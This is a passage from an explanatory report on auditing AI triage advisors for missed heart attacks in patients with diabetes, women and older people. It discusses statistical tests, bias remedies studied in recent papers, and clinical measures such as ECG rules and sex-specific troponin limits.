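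The advisor receives only what each patient reported on arrival. A discharge summary would hint at the diagnosis, because its author already knew it. The auditor also samples 680 heart attack patients with chest pain from each group.

| Confirmed heart attacks | With diabetes | Without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, with chest pain | 34 of 680 (5%) | 34 of 680 (5%) |
| Missed, without chest pain | 102 of 680 (15%) | 68 of 680 (10%) |
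| Miss rate in the registry's mix of cases | 8.8% | 6.55% |

Among painless heart attacks, the miss rate is 15% for people with diabetes, the highest of any group and 5 points higher than for people without diabetes (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 8.5). Across all heart attacks, the gap is 2.25 points. About 0.35 points of that is a case-mix effect, because a larger share of heart attacks in people with diabetes are painless. The other 1.9 points come from the higher miss rate for painless cases in people with diabetes.

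To find out whether the word "diabetes" causes those extra misses, the auditor makes two versions of each of the 1,360 painless cases, one with diabetes and one without. The medicines and blood sugar readings have to change too, or the record will contradict itself. The advisor's usual answer over ten runs differs between the two versions in 136 pairs. The answer for the version with diabetes is less urgent in 54 of those pairs and more urgent in 82, a directional ratio of 0.66.

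Mentioning diabetes therefore makes this advisor more cautious, which is medically reasonable, yet it still misses more of the real patients with diabetes, probably because they differ from other patients in other ways. They may be older, or report only tiredness where others report breathlessness. The auditor can check this by comparing patients with and without diabetes who are of similar age and have similar complaints. If the ratio had been well above 1, the auditor would next have read the advisor's answers to see whether, for instance, it was blaming nausea on metformin, a common diabetes drug.

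The last part of the audit covers people with the same complaints who are not having a heart attack. Suppose the advisor sends 20% of these people to emergency care if they have diabetes and 15% if they don't, and that heart attacks cause 8% and 4% of the complaints in the two groups, as before. Out of 10,000 people with diabetes, the advisor would tell 7,480 that they don't need emergency care, and 120 of them (1.6%) would be having a heart attack. Out of 10,000 people without diabetes, it would tell 8,200 the same, and 40 of them (0.5%) would be having one. Among people told they don't need emergency care, those with diabetes would be about three times as likely to be having a heart attack, even though the advisor sends a larger share of people with diabetes to emergency care.

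### Combined groups and multiple comparisons

An advisor might do well for women, for older people and for people with diabetes, but badly for older women with diabetes. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, three age bands, diabetes or not, and chest pain or not make 24 categories. At 680 confirmed heart attacks per category, the audit would need more than 16,000.

Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false finding. If an auditor makes 12 independent comparisons and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 46%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 12 comparisons, detecting the difference between 10% and 15% would then take about 1,200 cases per group instead of 680.

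*EQUITRIAGE* shows how easy it is to read too much into results from a small group. DeepSeek's directional ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients and 1.92 for Black patients, and Young and Matthews describe the bias as most pronounced for Hispanic and Asian patients. If Hispanic patients made up the same share of the test as of the emergency department, their ratio is based on about 106 flips, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 4.3. The difference between the Hispanic and Black ratios could easily be due to chance.

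A strict correction for multiple comparisons also makes real gaps easier to overlook. For a safety audit, it is better to name a few comparisons in advance, apply the correction to those, and publish the miss rate and margin of error for every other group as leads for the next audit.

### Monitoring after release

Developers can change a model at any time, so an audit applies only to the version the auditor tested. Running the same private set of cases after every update is the quickest way to catch a decline. Relying on real patients alone would be too slow. If a hospital uses its advisor on 20 painless heart attacks a month in people with diabetes, collecting 680 cases would take almost three years. The cases in the test set have to stay private because a model trained on them could reproduce the answers.

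Audits still need data from real patients, because populations and medical practice change. Young and Matthews recommend tracking flip rates by group, recording each AI recommendation next to the clinician's final decision, and going back to unaided triage when the two often disagree. This would catch sudden failures, but it treats the clinician as the standard. A model that began to overlook the same patients as the nurses would appear to improve. Hospitals can avoid this by linking each recommendation to the patient's later diagnosis. The developer of a public chatbot usually doesn't learn the diagnosis, so it would have to ask users for permission to follow up or work with a health system that can track their diagnoses.

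### Published tools

Existing tools cover parts of such an audit. Pfohl and colleagues published EquityMedQA, 4,619 test questions designed to provoke biased answers. They also published forms for rating answers on six kinds of bias, such as stereotyping and inaccuracy for some groups. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to these questions and 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions.

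This method can overlook errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, but only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. The method is useful for finding harmful statements, but it doesn't measure miss rates, because most of its questions don't describe a patient with a known diagnosis.

STANDING Together helps an auditor judge whether a dataset is suitable. Its creators intend it to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems to include in the write-up. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied this guideline to 23 studies of kidney medicine, found that few addressed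 fairness or bias and many left out details of their prompts. Others need the prompts to repeat an audit, though even complete reporting doesn't make an advisor safe.

### What US and EU rules require

US rules focus more on hospitals and products sold for medical use than on general chatbots. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required hospitals and others that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't prescribe a particular test.

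A separate US rule, HTI-1, requires developers of certified health record software to disclose how predictive tools were built and tested, including for fairness. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing those disclosure requirements, so hospitals should check the current text before relying on them. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment, and its January 2025 draft guidance recommends reporting results by subgroup. Whether the agency's device rules cover a chatbot depends largely on what its developer intends it to do.

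The EU's AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to check their data for biases that could affect health, test accuracy and monitor the systems after release. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists itself, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Software that companies market for diagnosis already needs clinical evidence under EU medical device law. None of these US or EU rules sets a maximum miss rate or a maximum gap between groups.

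## Changes to the AI system and the evidence for them

If an audit shows that an AI advisor misses more emergencies in one group than in another, developers can change what the model reads, how they instruct or train it, and how its estimates become advice. Researchers have measured the effect on gaps between groups for only some of these changes, and they did not examine heart attacks without chest pain separately in any of the tests below.

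| Evidence so far | Remedy | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on a group gap | Hiding name, age and sex | Triage of women and men |
| | Fairness instruction | Triage of women and men |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | Triage of women and men |
| | Training on swapped pairs | General questions, by sex and race |
| | Training that protects the worst-served group | Medical images, by age and sex |
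| Tested mainly on average accuracy | Retrieving guidelines and past cases | Triage at one hospital |
| | Training with penalties for undertriage | Triage of children |
| | Asking for missing facts | Diagnosis |
| Untested | Combining the answers to both swapped versions | |
| | Judging urgency by the dangerous diagnoses not yet excluded | |

### Hiding the patient's name, age and sex

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews ran every case through each model with an ordinary prompt and again with three possible remedies. Each cell below gives the model's agreement with the triage nurses (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) and then the flip rate when the researchers swapped the patient's sex.

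| Model | Ordinary prompt | Name, age and sex hidden | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60, 11.7% | 0.58, 0.5% | 0.60, 11.7% | 0.01, 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54, 12.0% | 0.45, 11.9% | 0.51, 11.3% | 0.36, 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.46, 9.9% | 0.42, 4.8% | 0.42, 38.1% | 0.27, 46.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.50, 12.7% | 0.46, 13.5% | 0.43, 34.3% | 0.37, 46.9% |
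| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.44, 43.8% | 0.21, 63.5% | 0.37, 48.9% | −0.02, 63.9% |

Hiding the patient's details almost eliminated Gemini's flips and barely reduced its agreement with the nurses. A drop in flips was expected, because hiding these details makes the two versions of a case identical. DeepSeek's ratings flipped as often as before, but the flips no longer put women at a disadvantage, as the ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.00.

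Removing patients' names, ages and sexes reduced the models' agreement with the nurses. Gemini's agreement fell by only 0.014, but DeepSeek's fell by 0.089, more than the 0.05 that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable, and Nemotron's fell by more than half. Some of the lost agreement could have been with nurses' errors, but some probably reflects lost information about risk, because age helps predict it.

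The outcomes of older visitors to the same Boston hospital showed that age is evidence of danger. A model that isn't given patients' ages must give an 85-year-old and a 25-year-old the same rating if their complaints and vital signs match, so it will underrate the older patient, overrate the younger one, or both.

Sex can matter just as much for some complaints. Fainting with pain low in the abdomen may mean an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. If a model's input doesn't show that a 25-year-old patient is a woman, the model has little basis for predicting this and could give her a lower priority. Hiding sex would probably do less harm for chest pain. Without that information, a model might give the matched Australian men and women the average of their risks, which is still high enough to justify heart tests.

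A hospital could therefore hide the name, keep the age, and hide sex only for complaints where sex doesn't change the right advice. This is harder for a public chatbot because patients may type something like "I'm a 78-year-old woman." Even if software deletes "woman," an estrogen prescription or the patient's way of writing may still suggest her sex. Hiding her sex also doesn't help if the model would fail to recognize the same symptoms in any patient.

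### Telling the model to be fair

The fairness instruction told the models to use only clinical severity and to "treat identical clinical presentations identically regardless of who the patient is." It worked a little for Gemini, whose ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement. The ratio barely changed for DeepSeek, the model with the strongest bias against women (2.15 to 2.12).

The instruction made two other models worse. GPT-4.1 Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and its flips now went against men more often than against women. By the formula for the net difference, the gap went from 0.5 percentage points against women to 4.2 points against men. Mistral's flip rate nearly tripled without a clear bias in either direction. Young and Matthews suggest that such an instruction can destabilize a model by drawing attention to the details it should ignore. Another possible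 explanation is that the instruction made the ratings more random in general. Running identical cases under the same instruction would distinguish the two explanations.

The wording also listed age among the things to ignore, but a triage instruction should let the model use age as evidence of risk.

Aljohani and colleagues put a similar instruction in every prompt, but their models still changed many ratings when the researchers added a line about language or insurance. They did not test the models without the instruction, so their results don't show whether it helped. An instruction is easy to add, so people may be tempted to add one without checking its effect on the particular model.

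### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking the models to reason in steps produced the worst results. The prompt told them to identify the main complaint, evaluate the vital signs, consider the resources needed and then choose a level. Agreement with the nurses fell in all five models, and flip rates rose in four. The fifth, Gemini, was an exception only because it put 93% of patients at level 1, which left little room for its ratings to change.

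A ratio alone can mislead. DeepSeek's ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but the model flipped so much more often that women's net disadvantage roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

Young and Matthews think that a model that has to list risk factors treats each one as a reason for more urgency. Scoring errors could also explain part of the effect. The prompt numbered its steps and asked for the level on the last line, but the researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). If an answer was cut off before its last line, a program searching for a number from 1 to 5 might have taken the "1" of the first step as the level. The raw answers would show whether this happened.

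Many newer models are reasoning models, trained to work through problems before answering, but none of these five was. The results are a good reason to test "think step by step" before adding it to a triage prompt, but they are weak evidence about models that reason by default.

### Training on swapped pairs

Developers can also try to train a bias out of a model. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's sex or race. They first trained a small Qwen model on text with no mention of people. The resulting model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. Ordinary training with a reward model, which scores answers, made it more helpful but also made its answers differ more between groups. One cause was that the reward model tended to score the same answer higher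 when the prompt described a man or a white person.

One of their remedies scores every answer twice. Let *x* be the original prompt, *x*′ the swapped one, *y* the answer, and *y*′ the same answer with words such as "she" changed to "he". The training score is

½ [*r*(*x*, *y*) + *r*(*x*′, *y*′)],

where *r* is the reward model's score. An answer that scores well for only one group then loses credit. The method reduced stereotypes, but the model began adding whole paragraphs of unwanted comment on people's identity, perhaps because such comments scored well under both prompts. A more elaborate method worked better. It compared the answers written for each group after rewriting them for the same person, so that the reward model's own preference for a group cancelled out.

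All four methods Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The model remained about as helpful as with ordinary training. However, they tested general questions, not triage, and applied the methods only to pairs where they had decided that sex or race should make no difference. In triage, that decision is often the hard part. Training a model to give a man and a woman, both 25, the same advice about a headache seems right, but doing so for lower abdominal pain could be dangerous.

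### Training that protects the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error, so a small group of patients has little influence on the result. Suppose a model misses 30% of emergencies in a group that supplies 5% of the training cases, and 5% of emergencies in everyone else. Its overall miss rate is 6.25%. Halving the small group's miss rate to 15% would lower the overall rate by only 0.75 points.

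Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) writes the goal in a form equivalent to

minimize over models *f* the largest value of *L*(*g*, *f*) among the groups *g*,

where *L*(*g*, *f*) is the model's average error in group *g*. In the example, training would concentrate on the 5% of cases with the 30% miss rate until another group became the worst. The groups in that paper are patients who had different sets of tests, which is useful when clinicians test some people less than others.

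*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains the best comparison of such methods, using about 280,000 medical images, including X-rays, scans and photographs of skin. Its method, also called EQPO, gives more weight to groups that are small or have low scores. If one group is 100 times the size of another and both start with equal scores, the smaller group's share of the training influence rises from about 1% to 9%. The table shows the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often the model detects a condition that is present.

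| Training method | QoQ-Med3-8B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| With Group DRO | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| EQPO | 5.5 | 6.7 |

Both methods narrowed the gap in the first model but not in the second. Average accuracy rose slightly with both methods in both models, and EQPO added almost no computing time. Dai and colleagues emphasize a 42.7% reduction in another measure of the gap, but that result also comes from the first model. In MedGemma, the same measure fell by only about 9%.

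Group DRO also protects only the groups that someone has defined. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that it can leave an omitted group no better off, or even worse off, than ordinary training would. EQPO can form its own groups from cases of similar difficulty for the model, but the results were mixed. When Dai and colleagues withheld patients' age and sex from EQPO, the equal opportunity difference was 5.7 in the first model but 11.6 in the second, which was worse than with ordinary training. For triage, it would make sense to define groups by symptoms as well as by age, sex and diabetes. Protecting "people with a heart attack but no chest pain" would target the model's weakness directly and reduce any case-mix gap that results from it. The training data would need confirmed diagnoses, because nurses' triage levels might not identify the patients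 who most need protection.

### Retrieving guidelines and past cases

A system with retrieval looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested this on 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. For each patient, DeepSeek-V3 chose up to two sections of the local triage guidelines. The system also searched 3,000 other visits to the department for similar patients in the same age group and likely medical specialty. The model made separate provisional ratings from the general triage definitions, the guidelines and the similar cases, and then reconciled them.

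With retrieval, the model matched the level agreed by senior nurses in 80.2% of cases, compared with 54.2% without it. When the researchers grouped the five levels into immediate, urgent and nonurgent, overtriage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. Undertriage hardly changed, but judging from the published figures, the errors seem to have become more serious. Without retrieval, the model rated four urgent patients as nonurgent. With retrieval, it rated three patients who needed immediate care as urgent. With so few errors, this change could be due to chance, but better average accuracy can come with new misses.

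The researchers also checked what happened to 226 of the patients. Of the 130 who turned out to need urgent care, nurses had rated 13 as nonurgent, compared with 8 for the model without retrieval and 6 for the model with it. Retrieval more clearly reduced false alarms, from 30 to 19 among the 96 less serious cases.

Whether the plain model did better than the nurses depends on how much worse it is to miss one of these patients, by rating them as nonurgent, than to raise a false alarm. Wong and Wong treated a miss as twice as bad, which made the plain model slightly worse than the nurses. If a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad, the plain model did better on the same counts.

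Guidelines helped most with the most critical patients, and past cases helped most with those in the middle of the triage scale. For an older woman with nausea but no chest pain, a guideline passage warning that heart attacks can show as fatigue or nausea could give the model the information it needs. Past cases are riskier because nurses assigned their triage levels and may have underrated similar patients. The retrieval system also has to connect her symptoms to a possible heart problem to find the right passage. If it treats her nausea as a stomach complaint, it may retrieve guidance and past cases about stomach infections.

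The main results are averages, and the exploratory breakdown by age and sex included 105 women and 131 men, too few to reveal a modest gap in missed emergencies. Retrieval took about a minute per patient, which is acceptable for a second check but slow for a triage nurse with a queue.

### Penalizing undertriage in training

Developers can also penalize some errors more than others when training a model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on triage records from a children's emergency department in Seoul. They penalized undertriage more than overtriage, and added a further penalty for putting a level 1 or 2 child at level 4 or 5. The researchers compared the model with XGBoost, a conventional program that uses only structured data such as vital signs.

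| Result in 14,832 visits | Fine-tuned language model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the nurse | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Level 1 or 2 children rated 4 or 5 | 97 of 1,669 (5.8%) | 143 of 1,669 (8.6%) |
| Overtriage, all levels | 26.6% | 14.5% |

The language model made fewer of the extreme errors that carried the extra penalty than XGBoost did, but it overtriaged almost twice as often. It gave level 2 to only 28% of the children who needed it, compared with 62% for XGBoost. It put at least 60% of level 2 children at level 3, while XGBoost put at most 28% there (both calculated from the published figures). In a hospital where level 3 patients wait, the language model would be more dangerous. The model learned to avoid the errors with the heaviest penalty, so developers have to set that penalty at the point where a delay becomes harmful.

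The study can't show how much the penalties contributed, because the two programs differ in many other ways. A fair test would train the same language model with and without the penalties. The researchers looked at results by age group and symptom but didn't measure a gap between girls and boys. They also used the nurse's level as the reference. Guerra-Adames and colleagues fine-tuned a model on nurses' levels to reproduce the nurses' bias, and a penalty for undertriage can't correct a reference level that is too low. Training in the original study was cheap, though, because it used a single consumer graphics card.

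### Asking for missing facts before advising

An advisor that lacks an important fact could ask for it before recommending anything. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that give triage advice to patients, counts asking as the correct response to a vague message, provided the chatbot also gives brief safety precautions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes checking whether a chatbot asks key questions before it gives advice.

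Getting more information from patients could improve diagnosis, but only to a limited extent. In *MedClarify* (2026), removing the symptoms from written cases lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while removing laboratory results lowered it by 19.8. A patient at home can describe symptoms but usually can't provide laboratory results.

Simply telling a model to ask questions can make its diagnoses less accurate, as happened in MediQ, an earlier benchmark cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). Models may find it harder to use the answers than to choose the questions. *ELICITED* (2026) found that most models ask about similar high-priority matters early in a triage interview. But *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) argues that a model can settle on the patient's first complaint and give too little weight to what comes later. For example,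 if a woman first reports nausea and then mentions breathlessness, the model's advice might not change.

An advisor could use a short, fixed list of questions instead of relying on the model's first guess. It could ask every older adult with nausea or unusual tiredness about breathlessness, chest pressure, fainting and diabetes, whether or not that guess is a heart problem. This would make the conversation longer, and some people would abandon it. Wong suggests that conversation might reduce the gap between women and men, but did not test this.

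### Combining the answers to both versions

A hospital could use the swap test as a remedy by giving the model each case twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, and combining the two ratings. Young and Matthews propose taking the most common rating but report no results. Their rule also can't resolve a case where the two ratings differ, which is when it is needed, because neither rating is more common.

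Averaging the two ratings would remove the effect of sex but could leave a patient between two levels. Taking the more urgent rating is safer. Based on the flips in each direction, this would raise DeepSeek's ratings for about 8.2% of women and 3.8% of men, though many of those changes would only reflect the model's randomness. The method doubles the computation and adds some overtriage. It also needs exceptions for complaints where sex matters, and it can't help when the model underrates both versions. Researchers who have already run a swap test could estimate most of these effects from their existing ratings.

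### Judging urgency by the dangers not yet excluded

The last proposal changes the question that the advisor answers. Wong argues that the question should be whether the patient needs emergency evaluation, not which diagnosis is most likely. This would counter diagnostic substitution, where a likely but less urgent diagnosis lowers the urgency. In practice, an advisor could work as follows:

1. List the dangerous conditions that could cause the symptoms.
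2. Ask about facts that would make each one more or less likely.
3. Estimate the chance that the patient has any of those that remain.
4. Recommend emergency care if that chance is above a set threshold.

An AI advisor has to add together the chances of the dangerous conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 78-year-old woman has an 80% chance of a minor stomach infection, a 1.5% chance of a heart attack, a 1% chance of a serious infection and a 0.5% chance of a clot in the lung. An advisor that looks only at the most likely diagnosis will tell her to rest, and so will one that checks each danger separately against a 2% threshold. But her chance of having one of the three dangerous conditions is 3% if they don't overlap, which is above the threshold.

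The AI system also needs a rule for acting on the dangers it lists. In Wong's experiment, Gemini usually mentioned a possible mass to the 25-year-old woman with the headache but never told her to go to the emergency room.

The threshold comes from weighing a miss against a needless visit, as before. If a needless visit costs *C*, a missed emergency costs *D*, and the chance of an emergency is *p*, going is better when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pD*, which means

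*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, if a missed emergency is 50 times as harmful as a needless visit, and about 9% if it is 10 times as harmful. *D* should count only the harm that going to the hospital would prevent, so it is larger for a heart attack than for an illness that treatment can't change.

This rule lets an advisor use age and sex as evidence without giving a lower priority to everyone in a lower-risk group. The risk was about 9% for the Australian men with chest pain and 4.4% for the women. Both are well above 2%, so the advice would be the same.

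### How much overtriage a low threshold causes

With a threshold of 2%, about 49 of every 50 visits by people just above it are needless. Most people an advisor sends will have a higher risk than that, but the total number of needless visits can still be large. Suppose 10,000 people consult an advisor. If 200 have a 30% chance of an emergency, 800 have a 6% chance, 2,000 have a 3% chance and 7,000 have a 0.4% chance, the expected number of emergencies is 196.

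| Threshold | People sent | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Total cost, if one miss equals 50 needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 200 | 136 | 140 | 6,940 |
| 2% | 3,000 | 28 | 2,832 | 4,232 |
| None (send everyone) | 10,000 | 0 | 9,804 | 9,804 |

Lowering the threshold from 9% to 2% catches 108 more emergencies but causes 2,692 more needless visits, or about 25 for each extra emergency caught. That tradeoff is worthwhile if missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, but not if it is only 10 times as bad. No experiment can settle this ratio, because it depends on how people weigh death or lasting injury against wasted hours, medical bills and the exhaustion of a frail person who spends a night in a waiting room.

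A needless visit also does more harm when a hospital is crowded. In the Hong Kong department, urgent patients typically waited about 32 minutes and nonurgent patients about four hours. If too many people join the urgent line, the people who belong there wait longer, as happened in the simulation of a crowded Indian clinic. An advisor that can offer a same-day electrocardiogram or a call with a nurse could keep some of the people at 3% out of the emergency room without telling them to stay at home.

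A low threshold also won't protect patients whose risk the model badly underestimates. If a woman's chance of an emergency is 4% but the model estimates 1%, a system with a 2% threshold will still advise her to stay at home. A developer who adopts this rule would have to check the model's estimates against patients' later diagnoses, separately for women, older people and people with diabetes who don't have the expected symptoms.

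## Changes in care that catch unusual presentations

An electrocardiogram, which takes a few minutes, or a troponin test can detect a heart problem even when the patient doesn't mention chest pain. But someone has to order the test and act on the result.

### Heart tracings triggered by age and symptoms

Guidelines call for an electrocardiogram within about 10 minutes when someone comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Glickman, Shofer and colleagues (2012), in *Development and validation of a prioritization rule*, looked for a rule that would also cover patients without it. They used the records of about 3.6 million adult visits, which included 6,464 patients with a STEMI, the kind of heart attack that an electrocardiogram can show at once. Under their rule, a patient needs an immediate electrocardiogram if they are:

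- 30 or older with chest pain
- 50 or older with breathlessness, confusion, arm pain, weakness or fainting
- 80 or older with abdominal pain, nausea or vomiting

(MDedge's *Rule predicts which ED patients need immediate ECG* leaves out the symptoms in the last group.) The 78-year-old woman would qualify because she is breathless. If she mentioned only her nausea, she would not qualify, because the minimum age for that symptom is 80.

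When Glickman and colleagues applied the rule to a separate set of visits, it identified 91.9% of the STEMIs and missed about 8 in 100. A rule based on chest pain alone would have missed at least 22 in 100, because only 78% of the patients with a STEMI came in with chest pain. The researchers also report that 99.98% of the people the rule passed over had no STEMI, but that figure is high mostly because STEMIs are so rare that 99.82% of all visitors didn't have one.

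The rule was tested by calculation on old records, so the test doesn't show whether using the rule gets patients treated sooner or helps them live longer. The test also leaves out patients whose STEMI was never diagnosed. An electrocardiogram can look normal during an NSTEMI, so a patient who gets a prompt electrocardiogram may still need a troponin test.

There is some evidence that rules like this speed up care. At a Taiwanese hospital, people over 50 or with diabetes who came in with nausea, sweating or upper abdominal pain used to wait for a doctor according to their general triage level, which could mean 30 minutes at level 3. *A modified cardiac triage strategy reduces door to ECG time* reports that after the hospital changed its triage, patients with a STEMI had their electrocardiogram sooner. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have helped.

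Nurses in the Californian emergency departments can start an electrocardiogram without waiting for a doctor. Sax and colleagues found that for patients with a STEMI, the median time to order one was under five minutes whether or not nurses had undertriaged the patient. The comparison wasn't a trial, and a few patients may have waited far too long despite the low median, perhaps because they had no chest pain. Still, it suggests that a routine test can make up for some triage errors.

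The routine also needs little medical judgment. In the seven emergency departments covered by *Performance of Emergency Department Screening Criteria for an Early ECG*, a clerk or an electronic check-in kiosk could do the first check for a possible STEMI.

### Triage rules for older patients

The simplest adjustment for age would be to move every older patient up a triage level. In Nguyen's Boston data, about 3.3% of level 3 patients aged 80 and over became critically ill, so moving them all to level 2 would mean moving about 30 people for each one in danger. That might be reasonable in a quiet department, but in a full one the other 29 would compete for beds with patients already at level 2.

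A more selective rule would look for other signs of danger. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* followed older people who came in with vague complaints such as general weakness. Vital signs combined with the doctor's first impression of how ill the patient looked predicted death within 30 days better than vital signs alone. The study did not test whether patients did better under a new triage rule. The result also depends on a doctor seeing the patient, which usually happens after triage.

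### Lower troponin limits for women

The Edinburgh study found that a single troponin limit for both sexes misses more heart attacks in women. The largest test of separate limits is High-STEACS, a trial in 10 Scottish hospitals. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports its results for 22,562 women and 25,720 men.

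The hospitals began with an older troponin test and one limit for everyone, either 40 or 50 nanograms per liter. They then switched, some early and some late in random order, to a more sensitive test with limits of 16 for women and 34 for men. Laboratories ran both tests throughout but told doctors the result of only one. The researchers could therefore identify the patients whom the old test missed, both before and after the switch, and compare their outcomes.

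Myocardial injury means a troponin level above the limit for any reason. The new test and limits raised the number of women with myocardial injury by 42% and the number of men by 6%. The table covers everyone above the new limits, including those doctors did not know about before the switch.

| Patients with myocardial injury | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
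| Had an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Had an artery opened or bypassed | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| Started a statin | 11% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| New heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year | 18% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

Women got more treatment after the switch, but still much less than men, and their outcomes did not clearly improve. After adjustment, their rate of new heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths was 1.11 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33). For men it was 0.85 times (0.71 to 1.01), which may reflect a benefit but could be due to chance. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a similar result from Sweden, where separate limits increased heart attack diagnoses among 12,489 patients without a clear effect on outcomes.

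High-STEACS changed the test and the limits together, so it can't show the effect of the limits alone. A Canadian trial called CODE-MI should be able to, because its hospitals already use a sensitive test and change only the limit for women. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin* describes a plan for 30 hospitals to make that change in stages. The trial accepts patients with breathlessness or chest pain and follows them for two years. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn*, a 2026 copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 24,000 patients and lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. The researchers don't appear to have published the results.

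Trials so far haven't shown that separate troponin limits for men and women save lives, but heart specialists have adopted them. In August 2026, four international societies published a new definition of a heart attack, and the American Heart Association's summary says that sex-specific troponin limits now define myocardial injury. The British Heart Foundation's *New recognition of heart attacks mainly affecting women* describes using these limits as a requirement for hospitals and says the practice is already routine in the UK's National Health Service.

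### Why more diagnoses did not bring better outcomes

Most of the additional women in High-STEACS had not had the kind of heart attack that a stent can treat. Physicians agreed on a diagnosis for 1,270 of the women whom only the new limits identified. About a third (401) had that kind, called a type 1 heart attack, in which a diseased artery suddenly becomes blocked or narrowed. Roughly 195 had a type 2 heart attack, in which another illness leaves the heart short of oxygen, and 673 had heart damage from another cause, such as heart failure.

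Doctors also treated women less often than men with the same diagnosis. After the switch, 35% of women with a type 1 heart attack had an artery opened or bypassed, compared with 57% of men, and 31% started a statin, compared with 41%. Part of this gap may be justified. Varghese and Wenger note that women more often have heart attacks without a badly narrowed artery, and that these procedures damage women's blood vessels more often. But they also cite pooled trials in which early angiograms, followed by treatment where needed, lowered the odds of death, another heart attack or readmission by a third in high-risk women, such as those with raised troponin. In an editorial quoted by Cardiovascular Business, Jaffe and Hayes argue that a test has no value unless doctors act on the result.

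A rough calculation shows how little effect the new diagnoses could have had. Of every 1,000 women above the new limits, the old test missed about 295. If 32% of those had a type 1 heart attack, that is 94 women, and if 35% of the 94 had an artery opened or bypassed, that is 33. Suppose the procedure cut their risk of a bad outcome within a year from 15% to 10%, an invented but generous figure. It would prevent fewer than two of the roughly 170 bad outcomes among the 1,000 women, too few for even a trial as large as High-STEACS to detect.

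Some women may also have received the wrong treatment. According to the British Heart Foundation, doctors may give beta-blockers to a woman whose artery went into spasm, when she needs drugs that widen the artery. Spasms and tears in the heart's arteries mainly affect women. The new definition counts them as primary heart attacks and calls for an angiogram to confirm them. If hospitals follow it, women with these conditions are more likely to get treatment that fits the cause.

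Troponin also rises with age, which complicates setting a limit for older women. *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Mair, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the upper limit of normal for one common test is more than twice as high in people over 70 as in people under 50. Women with a suspected heart attack are on average about 10 years older than men with one, so raising the limit for their age may cancel out lowering it for their sex. Mair finds better support for adjusting limits for age than for sex. However, raising the limit for older people mainly reduces false alarms, so it wouldn't help find a heart attack that a nurse has overlooked.

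### Software that combines troponin with other facts

A program called CoDE-ACS, which is not a language model, replaces the single limit with a probability. It uses a patient's troponin level, age, sex, other illnesses and the time since symptoms began to score the chance of a heart attack from 0 to 100. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a 2026 review, says the program's developers trained it on 10,038 patients and tested it on another 10,286. It rated 61% of patients as low probability, compared with 27% for fixed troponin limits. Of the patients it rated low, 99.6% were not having a heart attack, which leaves about 25 heart attacks among some 6,300 people.

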